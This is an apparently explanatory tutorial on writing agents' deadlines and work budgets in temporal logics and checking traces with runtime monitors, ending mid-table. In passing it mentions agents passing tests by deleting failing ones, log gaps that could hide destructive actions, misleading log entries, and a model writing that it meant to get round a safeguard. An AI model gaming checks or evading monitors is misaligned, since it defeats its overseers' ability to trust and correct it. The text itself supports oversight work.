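# Specifying and monitoring time-bounded goals for AI agents from partially observed traces

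## Goals with time limits, and the traces they are judged on

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, querying an outside service, or messaging another agent. The system is usually built around a large language model. A tool call is one use of a tool. The model names the tool and supplies the arguments, the surrounding software runs it, and the model reads the result before choosing its next step. People often set time limits on an agent's work. For example, the agent may have to finish by a deadline, work for no more than a set number of minutes, or stop when someone tells it to. An instruction with such a limit is a time-bounded goal.

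Deciding whether a run met such a goal requires an exact statement of the goal and a record of the run. This record, called a trace, is a time-stamped list of what the agent did and what happened to it. A monitor is a program that checks a trace against a formula and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or undetermined. The study of monitors is called runtime verification. Bollig's (2026) lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, *Runtime Verification*, contrast it with model checking, which explores in advance everything a model of the system could do. A monitor does not need such a model, which is useful for agents because nobody has a complete description of what a language model may do next.

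Time limits matter more as runs get longer. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before stopping, and found a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat. Anthropic's November 2026 guide, *Building always-on agents*, describes agents that run indefinitely and act across many sessions.

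The usual safeguards judge one action at a time, which also makes them less reliable on long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports on internal use of a model trained for long tasks. In some of its action sequences, each step looked acceptable but the outcome was one that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, and before restoring it added a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session. The monitor looks for signs of trouble, and OpenAI does not describe it as checking a formula. OpenAI also found its models worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so they may forget a deadline or budget that a user mentions once at the start. The company is reporting on its own systems and gives no failure rates. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime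 monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but with guarantees that cover only single steps or short horizons.

### A repair job due in 40 minutes

At minute 0, a user tells an agent to repair a failing test suite, the set of automatic checks that a program has to pass. The agent must finish by minute 40 and may spend at most 25 minutes working.

| Minute | Event | State from then on |
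|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user assigns the task and the agent starts | Working |
| 12 | The agent asks for approval of a change | Waiting |
| 20 | The approval arrives and the agent resumes | Working |
| 31 | The tests pass and the agent finishes | Complete |

The deadline applies to elapsed time, which is the clock time since the user assigned the task, including pauses. The tests pass after 31 minutes, nine minutes before the deadline. The budget applies to working time, which is the total time during which one of the agent's model or tool calls was in progress. The agent works for 12 minutes before the wait and 11 after it, so it uses 23 of the 25 minutes in its budget. If the user had meant the 25 minutes as elapsed time, the same run would have failed.

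For simplicity, the calls in the example follow one another without a pause within each stretch of work. If two tool calls ran in parallel for three minutes, they would count as three minutes of working time, not six.

Two variants of the run will be needed.

In the *stop variant*, the user orders a stop at minute 24, and the order must take effect within one minute. The agent's last tool call ends at minute 24.5, so the agent has obeyed the order with half a minute to spare. It has worked for 16.5 minutes, and the tests never pass. The instruction as worded leaves open whether the user still holds the agent to the minute-40 deadline.

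In the *gap variant*, nobody orders a stop and the tests pass at minute 31 as before, but the agent's records from minutes 22 to 28 are missing.

Neither the wait nor the stop is exotic. In a sample of 500,000 completed Claude Code turns, Anthropic found that the agent had stopped to get approval or confirmation in 11% of cases. Users with around ten sessions behind them interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping, so the 11% is approximate.)

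### A goal as a set of traces

Written out as a sequence of events with times, the run in the table becomes

({assign, start}, 0) ({end, ask}, 12) ({approve, start}, 20) ({end, pass}, 31)

where *start* and *end* mark the edges of a stretch of work. Logicians call such a sequence a timed word. Each position holds a set of propositions, true at that position, and a time, and the times never decrease.

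The goal divides the timed words that the repair job could produce into those from runs that did what the user asked and those from runs that did not. Only this division matters for judging runs, so the goal can be identified with the set of traces that fulfil it. Bollig defines the language of a formula φ, written L(φ), as the set of traces on which φ holds. Goals can then be combined with set operations. The runs that meet both the deadline and the budget are the intersection of two sets, and moving the deadline from 40 to 35 shrinks the set of runs that meet the deadline.

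A user can judge an agent's trace without knowing how the agent works. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) describes a person who sends a buyer agent to an online marketplace to find the cheapest ticket to a particular concert, but who cannot inspect the agent. The person writes a formula over two things that are visible at every step, the ticket on offer and the ticket the agent has bookmarked. If the offer is for the right concert and is cheaper than the bookmarked ticket, the agent must bookmark it instead. Otherwise, the bookmark must stay the same. Any agent whose trace satisfies the formula has behaved as the person wanted.

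This approach has drawbacks. Membership in a set is all or nothing, so a repair that finishes at minute 40.1 fails just as one that finishes at minute 400 does. Also, some requirements, such as "finish within 40 minutes in nine runs out of ten", apply to a collection of runs, so no single trace can satisfy or violate them. Bollig mentions the wider class of hyperproperties, which relate several executions to one another and need different monitors.

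### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic describes these sets with a handful of operators. The central one is *until*, written U. Gianola and colleagues define it for finite traces, and with positions numbered from 1 to n their clause comes to this:

φ U ψ holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j.

*Eventually*, written ◇φ, abbreviates "true U φ" and means that φ holds now or at some later position. *Always*, written □φ, abbreviates ¬◇¬φ and means that φ holds now and at every later position. Many authors write F for ◇ and G for □.

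On the trace above, ◇pass holds at position 1, because position 4 contains *pass*. The formula □¬stop holds as well, since no position contains *stop*. A rule with more content is that an agent which has asked for approval must not resume before it arrives:

□(ask → (¬start U approve))

Only position 2 contains *ask*, so only position 2 needs checking. The rule holds there because position 2 contains no *start* and the approval comes at position 3. If the user had never replied, the formula would be false even if the agent had waited to the end, because *until* requires its right-hand side to occur. A user who does not want to blame the agent in that case has to write (¬start U approve) ∨ □¬start after the arrow, which is also true if the agent never starts.

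Definitions of until differ in whether they consider the current position. Bollig uses a strict version, which looks only at later positions. He prefers it partly because timed logics often have to measure the time to the *next* occurrence of something, and an occurrence at the present moment would interfere with that measurement. His infinite traces also suit systems that never terminate, such as an always-on agent, whereas a repair job ends and fits finite traces. The choice between finite and infinite traces matters less for a deadline, because by minute 40 the agent has either finished or missed the deadline, and nothing it does afterwards can change that.

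None of these operators measures time. ◇pass is true whether the tests pass at minute 31 or at minute 3,100. To express "within 40 minutes", the operator needs a time interval, which metric temporal logic supplies. A limit such as "at most 25 minutes of work" needs a duration term that adds up separate stretches of work.

### Events and states that last

The trace records *start* at minute 20 and *end* at minute 31, but has no entry at minute 25. A reader can infer that the agent was working at minute 25 by assuming that work continues from *start* to *end*, but a formula includes that assumption only if its author writes it in.

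*Pointwise* semantics evaluates a formula only at the positions of the timed word, while *continuous* semantics evaluates it at every moment, whether or not there is an entry. The two can therefore give different results for the same record. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) gives an example in which a formula fails under pointwise semantics merely because no event lies exactly one time unit before another. Under continuous semantics, the formula can refer to that moment even though no event occurs then. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic (Technical Report)* (2017) gives an industrial reason to prefer continuous semantics. In the Siemens system it describes, a sensor's next value enters the log only when it exceeds the previous one by a fixed margin, and things happen between entries.

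A monitor that checks a rule only at logged instants can miss a violation of a stop order. Suppose that a tool call begins at minute 23, the stop order arrives at minute 24, and the call ends at minute 30, and that the log has entries only at these times. The rule is that no call may be in progress from one minute after the order onwards, so the agent breaks it from minute 25 to minute 30. The monitor detects no violation because the rule does not yet apply at the first two entries, and the call is over by the third.

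The remedy is to define the lasting state from the events. The past-time counterpart of until is *since*, written S, and the formula

¬end S start

holds at a moment if a *start* occurred then or earlier and no *end* has occurred after it, up to and including that moment. Evaluated continuously on the repair job, it holds from 0 up to 12 and from 20 up to 31, which are the 23 minutes of working time. Events themselves do not last in this way. *On the Decidability and Complexity of Some Fragments of Metric Temporal Logic* (2013) keeps the two apart even when it evaluates formulas at every moment: an event holds only at its own instant, whereas in a timed state sequence the system remains in a state until a change takes place. When an agent runs several calls in parallel, each *end* also has to match its own *start* through an identifier. Otherwise the end of one call would switch "working"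 off while another was still running.

### What was asked, what happened, what the record shows

A verdict on a run depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

The formula states what the agent was asked to do, but it may not capture what the user meant. For example, the event *pass* occurs whenever the tests pass, even if they pass because the agent deleted the failing ones. A formula that relies on this event can be satisfied without the code being fixed, however exact the formula is. Automatic translation does not yet solve this problem. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning. PDDL is not a temporal logic, so these figures suggest that translating into temporal formulas is difficult but do not measure how difficult. An agent's report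 of success also does not establish that it did what the user meant. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers an internal OpenAI assessment running to October 2026, in which agents completed 46% of such tasks without human help, but apparently complete work could still contain mistakes that needed substantial correction.

One full sequence of events happened, whether or not anything recorded it. In the gap variant, the agent worked from minute 22 to minute 28, and its total working time was 23 minutes.

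The record accounts for less, only 17 minutes of work: 12 before the wait, two from 20 to 22 and three from 28 to 31. Bollig treats an observer's view as a projection of the run, which keeps the observable propositions and drops the rest, and he calls two runs indistinguishable when their projections coincide. The real run could leave the same record as one in which the agent sat idle from 22 to 28, or one in which it spent those minutes deleting a colleague's files. Bollig's timed chapter assumes that the observer sees every timestamp correctly, but agent logs often don't meet that assumption. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined three published collections of agent runs and found that all of them recorded the order of the calls but none had real timestamps. No monitor could check a 40-minute deadline on such records.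 Entries can also arrive late, carry the wrong time or come from someone who wants to mislead the monitor.

Even a perfect trace records an agent's behaviour, not its motives. For Kekatos and colleagues, the trace consists of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, and their monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. In the stop variant, the last tool call ends at 24.5. The agent may have read the order and complied, or it may have crashed or run out of things to try. If the trace is the same in each case, the verdict is also the same, and the stop rule holds. Some systems also log the reasoning that a model writes out, and OpenAI reports a case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to get round a safeguard. A trace can include such text as another event, which is evidence that the model wrote those words at that time. A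 temporal formula cannot determine whether they give the real cause of what the agent did next.

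## Deadlines in metric temporal logic

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. For example, ◇pass, "the tests eventually pass", can become ◇[0,40] pass, "the tests pass within 40 minutes". Koymans introduced the logic in 1990, and *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* describes it as a central formalism for specifying real-time systems. *Timed Temporal Logics*, a 2017 survey by Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, begins with a rule of the same form as the repair agent's deadline: a repair must follow any problem within five minutes.

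If p is any proposition and I any interval of non-negative numbers, the formulas of MTL are

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U_I φ | φ S_I φ

The interval in φ U_I ψ adds one condition to the untimed clause for until. For the formula to hold at position i, the position j at which ψ holds must also satisfy τⱼ − τᵢ ∈ I, where τᵢ is the time of position i. ◇_I and □_I abbreviate formulas with U_I just as ◇ and □ do with U. *Since* (S_I) works the same way towards the past. An operator without an interval has no time limit. Most of the literature, like Bollig, uses the strict until. Alur, Feder and Henzinger define the non-strict operators from the strict ones in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* and note that the reverse is impossible.

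For the repair job, "done" means that the tests pass, so the deadline is □(assign → ◇[0,40] pass). We evaluate this formula from the inside out, finding first where ◇[0,40] pass holds, then where the implication holds, and finally whether it holds everywhere.

| Position | Minute | Contains *assign*? | Minutes until *pass* | ◇[0,40] pass | assign → ◇[0,40] pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | No | 0 | True | True |
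| 3 | 20 | No | 11 | True | True |
| 2 | 12 | No | 19 | True | True |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 31 | True | True |

The last column is true at every position, so the agent met the deadline. With a limit of 30 minutes, ◇[0,30] pass would still hold at positions 2, 3 and 4, because the interval is measured from the position being evaluated, not from the start of the trace. But it would fail at position 1, the only one that contains *assign*, so the whole formula would be false.

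The □ at the front makes the formula apply to every job the user assigns, so a second repair job that arrives at minute 50 is due by minute 90.

### Other time limits

An earliest start, a recurring duty and a minimum rest need only small changes to the deadline formula.

| Instruction | Formula | On the repair job |
|---|---|---|
| Finish within 40 minutes of the assignment | □(assign → ◇[0,40] pass) | True: the tests pass after 31 minutes |
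| Do not start until 5 minutes after the assignment | □(assign → □[0,5) ¬start) | False: the agent starts at minute 0 |
| Report at least every 15 minutes until the tests pass | □((assign ∨ report) → ◇(0,15] (report ∨ pass)) | False: there is neither a report nor a pass by minute 15 |
| After a stretch of work, rest for at least 2 minutes | □(end → □[0,2) ¬start) | True: work ends at minute 12 and resumes at 20 |

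A round bracket excludes the endpoint, so an agent that starts at exactly minute 5 obeys the earliest-start rule. In the reporting rule, the round bracket after the diamond prevents a report from fulfilling its own duty. The simpler formula □◇[0,15] report lacks that protection. If a log contained two reports an hour apart and nothing else, the formula would hold at both entries, since each report lies zero minutes from itself. (The version in the table assumes that the agent sends no reports from the moment the tests pass.)

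Some timing rules refer to past events. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a robot that must turn its camera on well before using it, because the camera needs time to initialise. If initialising takes five seconds, the rule is □(use → (¬off S_[5,∞) on)). Whenever the robot uses the camera, it must have turned the camera on at least five seconds earlier and not turned it off since.

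### Why a missed deadline is final

Suppose that a monitor is following the repair job live, and that at minute 500 the tests have still not passed. ◇pass is not yet refuted, because the tests could pass at minute 501. However long the trace grows, some continuation of it contains *pass*, so no finite part of a continuing run can refute the formula. (If the run is over and the trace is complete, ◇pass is simply false.)

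With a deadline, a late pass no longer satisfies the goal. Whether ◇[0,40] pass holds at minute 0 depends only on what happens up to and including minute 40. If the clock moves past minute 40 without a pass, the formula is false in every continuation, and the trace so far is what *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* calls a bad prefix. A pass at minute 40 still counts because the interval includes its endpoint. With [0,40) it would not count, so the formula is refuted as soon as the clock reaches minute 40 without an earlier pass.

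To report a missed deadline, the monitor also needs evidence that minute 40 has passed. If the trace's last entry is at minute 24, the monitor must wait for an entry or clock reading from after minute 40. In theory, a trace could have infinitely many entries at minutes 0, 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, each halving the time left before minute 40. Even if the tests never pass in such a trace, the monitor can never report a missed deadline, because any finite prefix could still be followed by a pass at minute 40. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* excludes such traces by requiring the times in an infinite trace to grow without bound. This is a mild assumption for agents, which cannot take infinitely many steps in 40 minutes.

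### A trace on which the two semantics disagree

The evaluation above was pointwise, so it considered only the four entries in the trace. Continuous semantics gives the same verdict for the plain deadline because *assign* and *pass* occur only at entries. The two semantics can give different verdicts when one timed operator is nested inside another.

Suppose that the user splits the repair into two phases. Within 10 minutes, the agent should reach a point from which the tests pass within another 25 minutes:

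◇[0,10] ◇[0,25] pass

Under pointwise semantics, the formula is false for the repair job, because the only entry in the first 10 minutes is at minute 0 and the tests pass 31 minutes later. Under continuous semantics, it is true, because minute 8 also counts, although nothing happened then, and the tests pass 23 minutes after it.

Under continuous semantics, the limits of 10 and 25 minutes add up to 35, as most people would expect, and the two-phase formula is equivalent to ◇[0,35] pass. Under pointwise semantics, ◇[0,35] pass is true for the repair job, but the two-phase formula is false. An irrelevant log entry at minute 8, such as a routine status message, would make the two-phase formula true, so the verdict would depend on how often the software writes to its log.

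A formula can also be true under pointwise semantics but false under continuous semantics. Bouyer and colleagues consider a run with entries at times 0 and 3.2, in which the system stays in state a until it enters state c. With the strict until, (¬a) U c is true pointwise because there is no entry between the two at which to check ¬a. It is false under continuous semantics because the system was in state a the whole time.

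A user can recover pointwise verdicts under continuous semantics by adding a "silent" proposition that is true at every moment without an entry, and rewriting the formula to ignore those moments. Not every formula can be translated in the other direction, because MTL is strictly more expressive under continuous semantics.

### Exact instants and decidability

MTL's syntax allows the interval [40,40], which means "exactly 40 minutes from now". Alur and colleagues define metric interval temporal logic (MITL) by banning such single-instant intervals. An MITL formula can't require one event exactly 5 time units after another, but it can require it between 4.9 and 5.1 units after. The interval can be as narrow as the user likes, as long as it has some width.

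MITL bans single-point intervals but can still express some exact deadlines. The formula □[0,40) ¬pass ∧ ◇[0,40] pass uses only permitted intervals, yet it requires the first pass to come at exactly minute 40. MITL cannot express a rule such as □(p → ◇[5,5] q) in general, where many p's may occur before the first required q is due and other q's may occur in between.

The ban exists because, with exact timing, no algorithm can always decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some trace makes it true. Ouaknine and Worrell explain why in *On the Decidability of Metric Temporal Logic*. Time is dense, so a single time unit can hold any number of events, enough to encode the whole memory of a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory). Rules of the form "exactly one unit later" copy this memory into the next unit, with the changes made by one computing step. The resulting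 formula is satisfiable only if the machine eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

Ouaknine and Worrell showed that satisfiability over finite traces is decidable under pointwise semantics without past operators, although researchers had believed for many years that any logic able to express such rules was undecidable. In this setting, a formula can require each event to have a copy one unit later, but it cannot rule out extra events that are copies of nothing. It can therefore describe only a faulty machine, whose memory may gain symbols at random. Ouaknine and Worrell left the question open for infinite traces, where the 2017 survey reports that satisfiability is undecidable. Over infinite traces, a formula can require a state to recur forever, and whether a faulty machine can meet that requirement is undecidable.

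| Logic | Semantics and traces | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| MTL | Continuous | Undecidable |
| MTL with past operators | Pointwise | Undecidable |
| MTL, future operators only | Pointwise, finite timed words | Decidable, non-primitive recursive |
| MTL, future operators only | Pointwise, infinite timed words | Undecidable |
| MITL | Continuous | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

The same classification applies to model checking, which means deciding whether every run of a timed automaton (a finite-state machine with clocks) satisfies the formula. "Non-primitive recursive" means that the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. EXPSPACE-complete problems need memory exponential in the length of the formula. Alur and colleagues also show that MITL needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE) if every interval has the form "at most b" or "at least a",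 as the 40-minute deadline does.

Requiring every interval to have finite length also restores decidability, even if exact instants are allowed. *On Expressiveness and Complexity in Real-time Model Checking*, by Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, shows that satisfiability is again EXPSPACE-complete under this restriction. However, such formulas cannot include an unlimited "always". A larger logic in the same paper allows it, along with exact-time responses, and keeps model checking EXPSPACE-complete, but its satisfiability problem is undecidable.

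A program can still check a completed run, because a recorded trace is a single finite object, whereas satisfiability concerns infinitely many possible traces. For a trace with n entries and a formula with m subformulas, the checker computes n × m truth values, starting with the smallest subformulas. It scans at most n entries for each value, so the check takes at most about m × n² steps, even when the intervals are single instants. The deadline formula has five subformulas and the repair job's trace has four entries, so the checker computes 20 values.

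Experience with large industrial logs supports this. *Querying Log Data with Metric Temporal Logic* (Brandt, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2017) presents a rule language, based on a fragment of MTL, for finding events in recorded data. The language remains decidable even with single-instant intervals, and its queries scaled to datasets of up to 8.3 gigabytes.

Undecidability matters before a run begins, when a user might want to know whether any run could satisfy a deadline, a rest rule and a reporting duty together. No algorithm can answer such questions for all of MTL, but one exists for MITL, which contains all the formulas in the table of instructions. The same problem arises during a run, because a monitor that reports a violation at the earliest possible moment must determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the formula.

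### Goals that name a task or a file

Suppose the user assigns a repair at minute 0 and a documentation update at minute 5. The agent finishes the documentation at minute 30 and never finishes the repair. The formula □(assign → ◇[0,40] done) is still true for this run, because the single *done* event at minute 30 occurs within 40 minutes after both *assign* events.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves this by adding data. Its propositions take arguments, as in assign(repair), and its formulas can contain variables and quantifiers:

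□ ∀x (assign(x) → ◇[0,40] done(x))

The truth of a formula now depends on the position in the trace and the values chosen for the variables. The implication holds at every position when x = documentation, but it fails at minute 0 when x = repair because done(repair) never occurs. The formula is therefore false.

A specification needs variables because agents create files and subtasks as they go, and the user cannot list every name in advance. For a known set of tasks, separate propositions such as *assign-repair* and *assign-docs* would be enough. The rule □ ∀f (lock(f) → ◇[0,10] release(f)) requires the agent to release any file within 10 minutes of locking it, including files that did not exist when the user wrote the rule.

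Brandt and colleagues' rules use variables for the same purpose. Under one rule, a turbine v has a "power trip" when its output stays above 1.5 megawatts for at least 10 seconds and, at most 3 seconds later, stays below 0.15 megawatts for at least a minute. Without the variable, a high reading from one turbine and a low reading from another could together count as a trip.

### Deadlines computed during the run

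Variables in MFOTL can stand for tasks and files, but its interval endpoints must be constants. This is a problem when a deadline's length depends on the situation.

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, encountered this in a study of emergency vehicles that ask a roadside unit to change a traffic signal. The unit first has to check that the request and its own software are trustworthy, and its decision is useless once the vehicle has reached the junction. A vehicle at distance d, travelling at speed v, leaves it d/v seconds. The test conditions ranged from 20 metres at 110 km/h, which leaves about 0.65 seconds, to 150 metres at 50 km/h, which leaves 10.8. The natural formula,

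□ ∀r (request(r) → ◇[0,d/v] decision(r)),

is not in MFOTL, because d/v changes from one request to the next. Timed propositional temporal logic, in which formulas can start clocks of their own, does not solve the problem either, as it also compares those clocks only with constants.

The remedy is to carry the deadline as data. When the request arrives, the logging software computes the latest acceptable time, e, and writes it into the entry. The entry for the decision likewise contains the time u at which the unit took it. The rule then needs only an ordinary comparison of two numbers:

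□ ∀r ∀e (request(r, e) → ◇ ∃u (decision(r, u) ∧ u ≤ e))

The same method works for an agent told to finish "before the next scheduled build". The software looks up the time of the build and records it with the assignment.

Because the ◇ no longer has an interval, no finite trace of a continuing run can refute the formula. In the logic, u is just a number, so an entry written tomorrow could contain a time from today. If the longest possible deadline is known, adding it to the ◇ as a constant limit lets a finite trace refute the formula again. With ◇[0,11] in the vehicle example, a missing decision refutes the formula after 11 seconds, although the true deadline may have passed much earlier. A monitor can also compare e with its own clock, outside the formula.

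The verdict now also depends on the software that computes e. In the vehicle study, d/v is only an upper bound on the time available, because a real controller must also transmit the command and clear the junction, so a decision could satisfy the formula and still come too late. Nikou and colleagues did not run their rule on an MFOTL monitor, saying that this would test the encoding and not the requirement.

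### "Finish within an hour"

The instruction "finish within an hour" looks precise, but a user has to make several choices before it becomes a formula.

A deadline must specify which event starts the clock. Suppose that the user sends the instruction at 9:00, the agent waits in a queue until 9:10, and the task is complete at 10:05. The agent took 65 minutes from the message, which misses a 60-minute deadline, but only 55 minutes from its first action, which meets it. In MTL, the event to the left of the arrow starts the clock, so the user must choose between □(send → ◇[0,60] done) and □(start → ◇[0,60] done). (Whether a pause stops the clock is a separate question, covered under interruptions.) If the log lacks the right event, an earlier one can serve as a cautious check, because a task that finishes within an hour of the earlier event also finishes within an hour of the later one. Nikou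 and colleagues measured their delays this way, from one message before the request.

Two time limits measured from different events can interfere. In the vehicle study, the roadside unit relied on periodic security evidence about its own software, and that evidence could not be older than a set age when the unit decided. The unit collected the evidence before the request arrived, so the evidence was always at least as old as the request when the unit decided. If the age limit was no longer than the deadline, every late decision also relied on expired evidence. The system checked for expired evidence first, so it never reported a decision as late.

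A measured delay can be wrong if its start and end times come from different clocks. Suppose the server's clock is two minutes ahead of the user's laptop. The user sends the task at 9:00 by the laptop, and the agent finishes at 10:01 by the server. Subtracting one reading from the other gives 61 minutes, but the task took only 59, because it started at 9:02 by the server's clock. To avoid such errors, Nikou and colleagues computed every delay from two readings of the same clock.

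The choice between [0,60] and [0,60) matters when timestamps are coarse, even though the two intervals differ by a single instant. Alur and colleagues point out that two events five ticks apart on a digital clock may be as little as 4.1 or as much as 5.9 time units apart. If a log drops the seconds from its timestamps, a recorded difference of 60 minutes can stand for any real duration between 59 and 61. With [0,60], a run of 60.9 minutes can pass, and with [0,60), a run of 59.1 minutes can fail. A user who cannot accept any late run should limit the recorded difference to 59 minutes. This guarantees that the task took less than an hour, but it rejects some runs that finished in the last minute before the deadline.

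## Durations: limits on accumulated time

The deadline formula checks the repair job's 31 minutes of elapsed time against a limit of 40 minutes. The budget limits the job's total working time, which was 23 minutes spread over separate stretches. No two entries in the trace are 23 minutes apart, and an interval on ◇ or U limits only the time between two moments.

### Why deadline operators cannot express a budget

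If the user knows that the agent will pause exactly once, and the log records whole minutes, MTL can express the 25-minute budget as a list of 26 cases: the first stretch of work lasts at most 0 minutes and the second at most 25, or the first at most 1 and the second at most 24, and so on. The list grows to 351 cases for three stretches and 23,751 for five. If the number of pauses is unlimited, no finite list of this kind covers every run.

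With exact timestamps, MTL fails even for a single pause. Consider two runs that differ only in when the agent finishes:

| Event | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment, work starts | 0 | 0 |
| Work ends, agent asks | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Approval, work resumes | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Work ends, tests pass | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| **Working time** | **24.9** | **25.1** |

Only run A stays within the budget, but an MTL formula whose intervals have whole-minute endpoints gives both runs the same verdict. Such a formula uses the times only to compare the distance between two entries with whole numbers, and each comparison has the same result in both runs. For example, the second stretch lasts 12.5 minutes in run A and 12.7 in run B, both between 12 and 13. Endpoints in tenths of a minute would separate these two runs but not a similar pair that differs by hundredths, and any single formula has a limit on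 how fine its endpoints are. Whole-minute formulas also fail to separate the runs under continuous semantics, because warping time in the same way inside every minute, so that 0.6 moves to 0.8 while 0, 0.1 and 0.4 stay fixed, turns run A into run B and leaves every comparison with a whole number unchanged.

Pedro, Pereira and colleagues (2015) claim in *Monitoring for a decidable fragment of MTL-∫* that MTL and its fragments "fail to capture the notion of duration". They give no proof, but the two runs prove the claim for this budget.

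A user can avoid the problem by treating the total as data, as the vehicle study does with its computed deadlines. The logging software adds up the working time and writes it into each entry, and the formula compares the recorded number with 25. This works, but the formula no longer defines what counts as work.

### The Duration Calculus

Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn published a logic for such totals, the Duration Calculus, in 1991. It represents a state S as a function of time, S(t), that is 1 while the system is in the state and 0 otherwise (Furia, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2018, *Modeling Time in Computing*). The duration of S over an interval from b to e, written ∫S, is the integral of S(t) from b to e. Because S(t) is always 0 or 1, the integral is the total time the system spent in the state. Over the interval from 0 to 31, the repair job has ∫Working = 23.

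The length of the interval, written ℓ, is 31. Bouajjani, Echahed and Sifakis (1993), in *On model checking for real-time properties with durations*, point out that this length is also a duration, that of the formula "true". Elapsed time and working time are therefore the same kind of quantity, measured for different conditions.

A Duration Calculus formula is true or false of an interval, not of a moment. Its main operator, *chop*, cuts an interval into two adjacent parts. With chop written as a semicolon, the formula

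(∫Working ≤ 15) ; (∫Working ≤ 12)

holds over an interval if some cut leaves at most 15 minutes of work before it and at most 12 after it. It holds for the repair job with a cut at minute 12, and equally with a cut at minute 15, where the trace has no entry. The logic also assumes finite variability, meaning that a state changes only finitely often in a finite time.

The standard example is a gas burner that may leak while its flame is out. According to *Duration Calculus*, ventilation prevents a dangerous build-up provided that gas leaks for at most one twentieth of the time, over any interval of at least a minute. Without the one-minute minimum, the burner would break the rule at the first instant of any leak. With time in seconds, Konur (2010), in *A Survey on Temporal Logics*, writes the requirement as

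ℓ ≥ 60 → 20∫Leak ≤ ℓ.

*Towards Approximate Model Checking DC and PDC Specifications* (2012) has 19∫Leak − ∫NLeak ≤ 0 after the arrow, where NLeak means "not leaking". The two versions are equivalent because ℓ = ∫Leak + ∫NLeak. Formulas of this shape, called linear duration invariants, limit a weighted sum of durations. A user could choose the weights to reflect what an agent's time costs. If a minute on a large model costs three times as much as a minute on a small one, 3∫Large + ∫Small ≤ 45 limits spending to the cost of 45 minutes on the small model.

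The burner's design uses two simpler rules. The burner must stop any leak within one second, and after a leak it must not switch the gas on for 30 seconds. These rules imply the requirement. An interval with one or two leaks contains at most two seconds of leaking, and the requirement allows three even in a one-minute interval. Three one-second leaks, with two 30-second waits between them, take at least 63 seconds, so the share is at most 1/21. With more leaks the maximum share is lower. For example, four leaks take up at most 4 seconds out of at least 94.

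MTL can express both design rules because each limits a single stretch of time. Likewise, if an agent never works for more than 10 minutes at a stretch and rests for at least 10 minutes after each stretch, it works for at most 20 minutes out of any 40. A monitor without duration terms could therefore enforce the 25-minute budget indirectly, but it would also reject some runs that stay within the budget, such as the repair job, whose first stretch lasts 12 minutes.

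### Duration terms in MTL-∫

Lakhneche and Hooman (1995), in *Metric temporal logic with durations*, brought durations into MTL. Pedro and colleagues report that the resulting logic, MTL-∫, is more expressive than the Duration Calculus. Its syntax has two parts, terms (η) and formulas (φ):

η ::= α | x | f(η₁, …, ηₙ) | ∫^η φ

φ ::= p | R(η₁, …, ηₙ) | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U_∼γ φ | φ S_∼γ φ | ∃x φ

A term has a number as its value. It can be a constant α, a variable x, a function f of other terms, or a duration. A formula is true or false. The symbol R stands for any relation between numbers, such as "less than", and ∼ stands for < or =. For example, U_<40 means "until, in less than 40 minutes" and U_=40 means "until, in exactly 40 minutes".

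The indicator function 1_φ(t) is 1 if φ holds at time t and 0 if it does not. The value of the duration term ∫^η φ at time t is the integral of this function from t to t + η, which is the total time for which φ holds during the next η minutes.

The definitions of terms and formulas depend on each other. A program computes a duration from the times when the formula inside it is true, and it evaluates a formula that contains a comparison using the values of the terms compared. The recursion ends because each step moves to a smaller part of the expression. This mutual dependence lets a duration measure any condition that the logic can express, including one that contains deadlines or other durations.

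The definition sets the duration to 0 if the window length η is negative, which can surprise users. Suppose a user limits work "in the time left before the next build" and computes the window by subtraction. Once the build has started, the window is negative, so the duration is 0 and the agent satisfies the limit however much it works. Pedro and colleagues' three-valued version of the logic returns "infeasible" in such cases.

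### The agent's budget as a formula

The user's limit of 25 minutes becomes

□(assign → ∫^40 working ≤ 25)

where *working* stands for ¬end S start, the lasting state defined earlier. (The operators of MTL-∫ are strict and □ therefore skips the current moment, so a user of that logic has to add the implication at minute 0 separately.) The only assignment is at minute 0, so the window runs from 0 to 40:

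| From | To | ¬end S start | Indicator | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | True | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 20 | False | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 31 | True | 1 | 11 |
| 31 | 40 | False | 0 | 0 |

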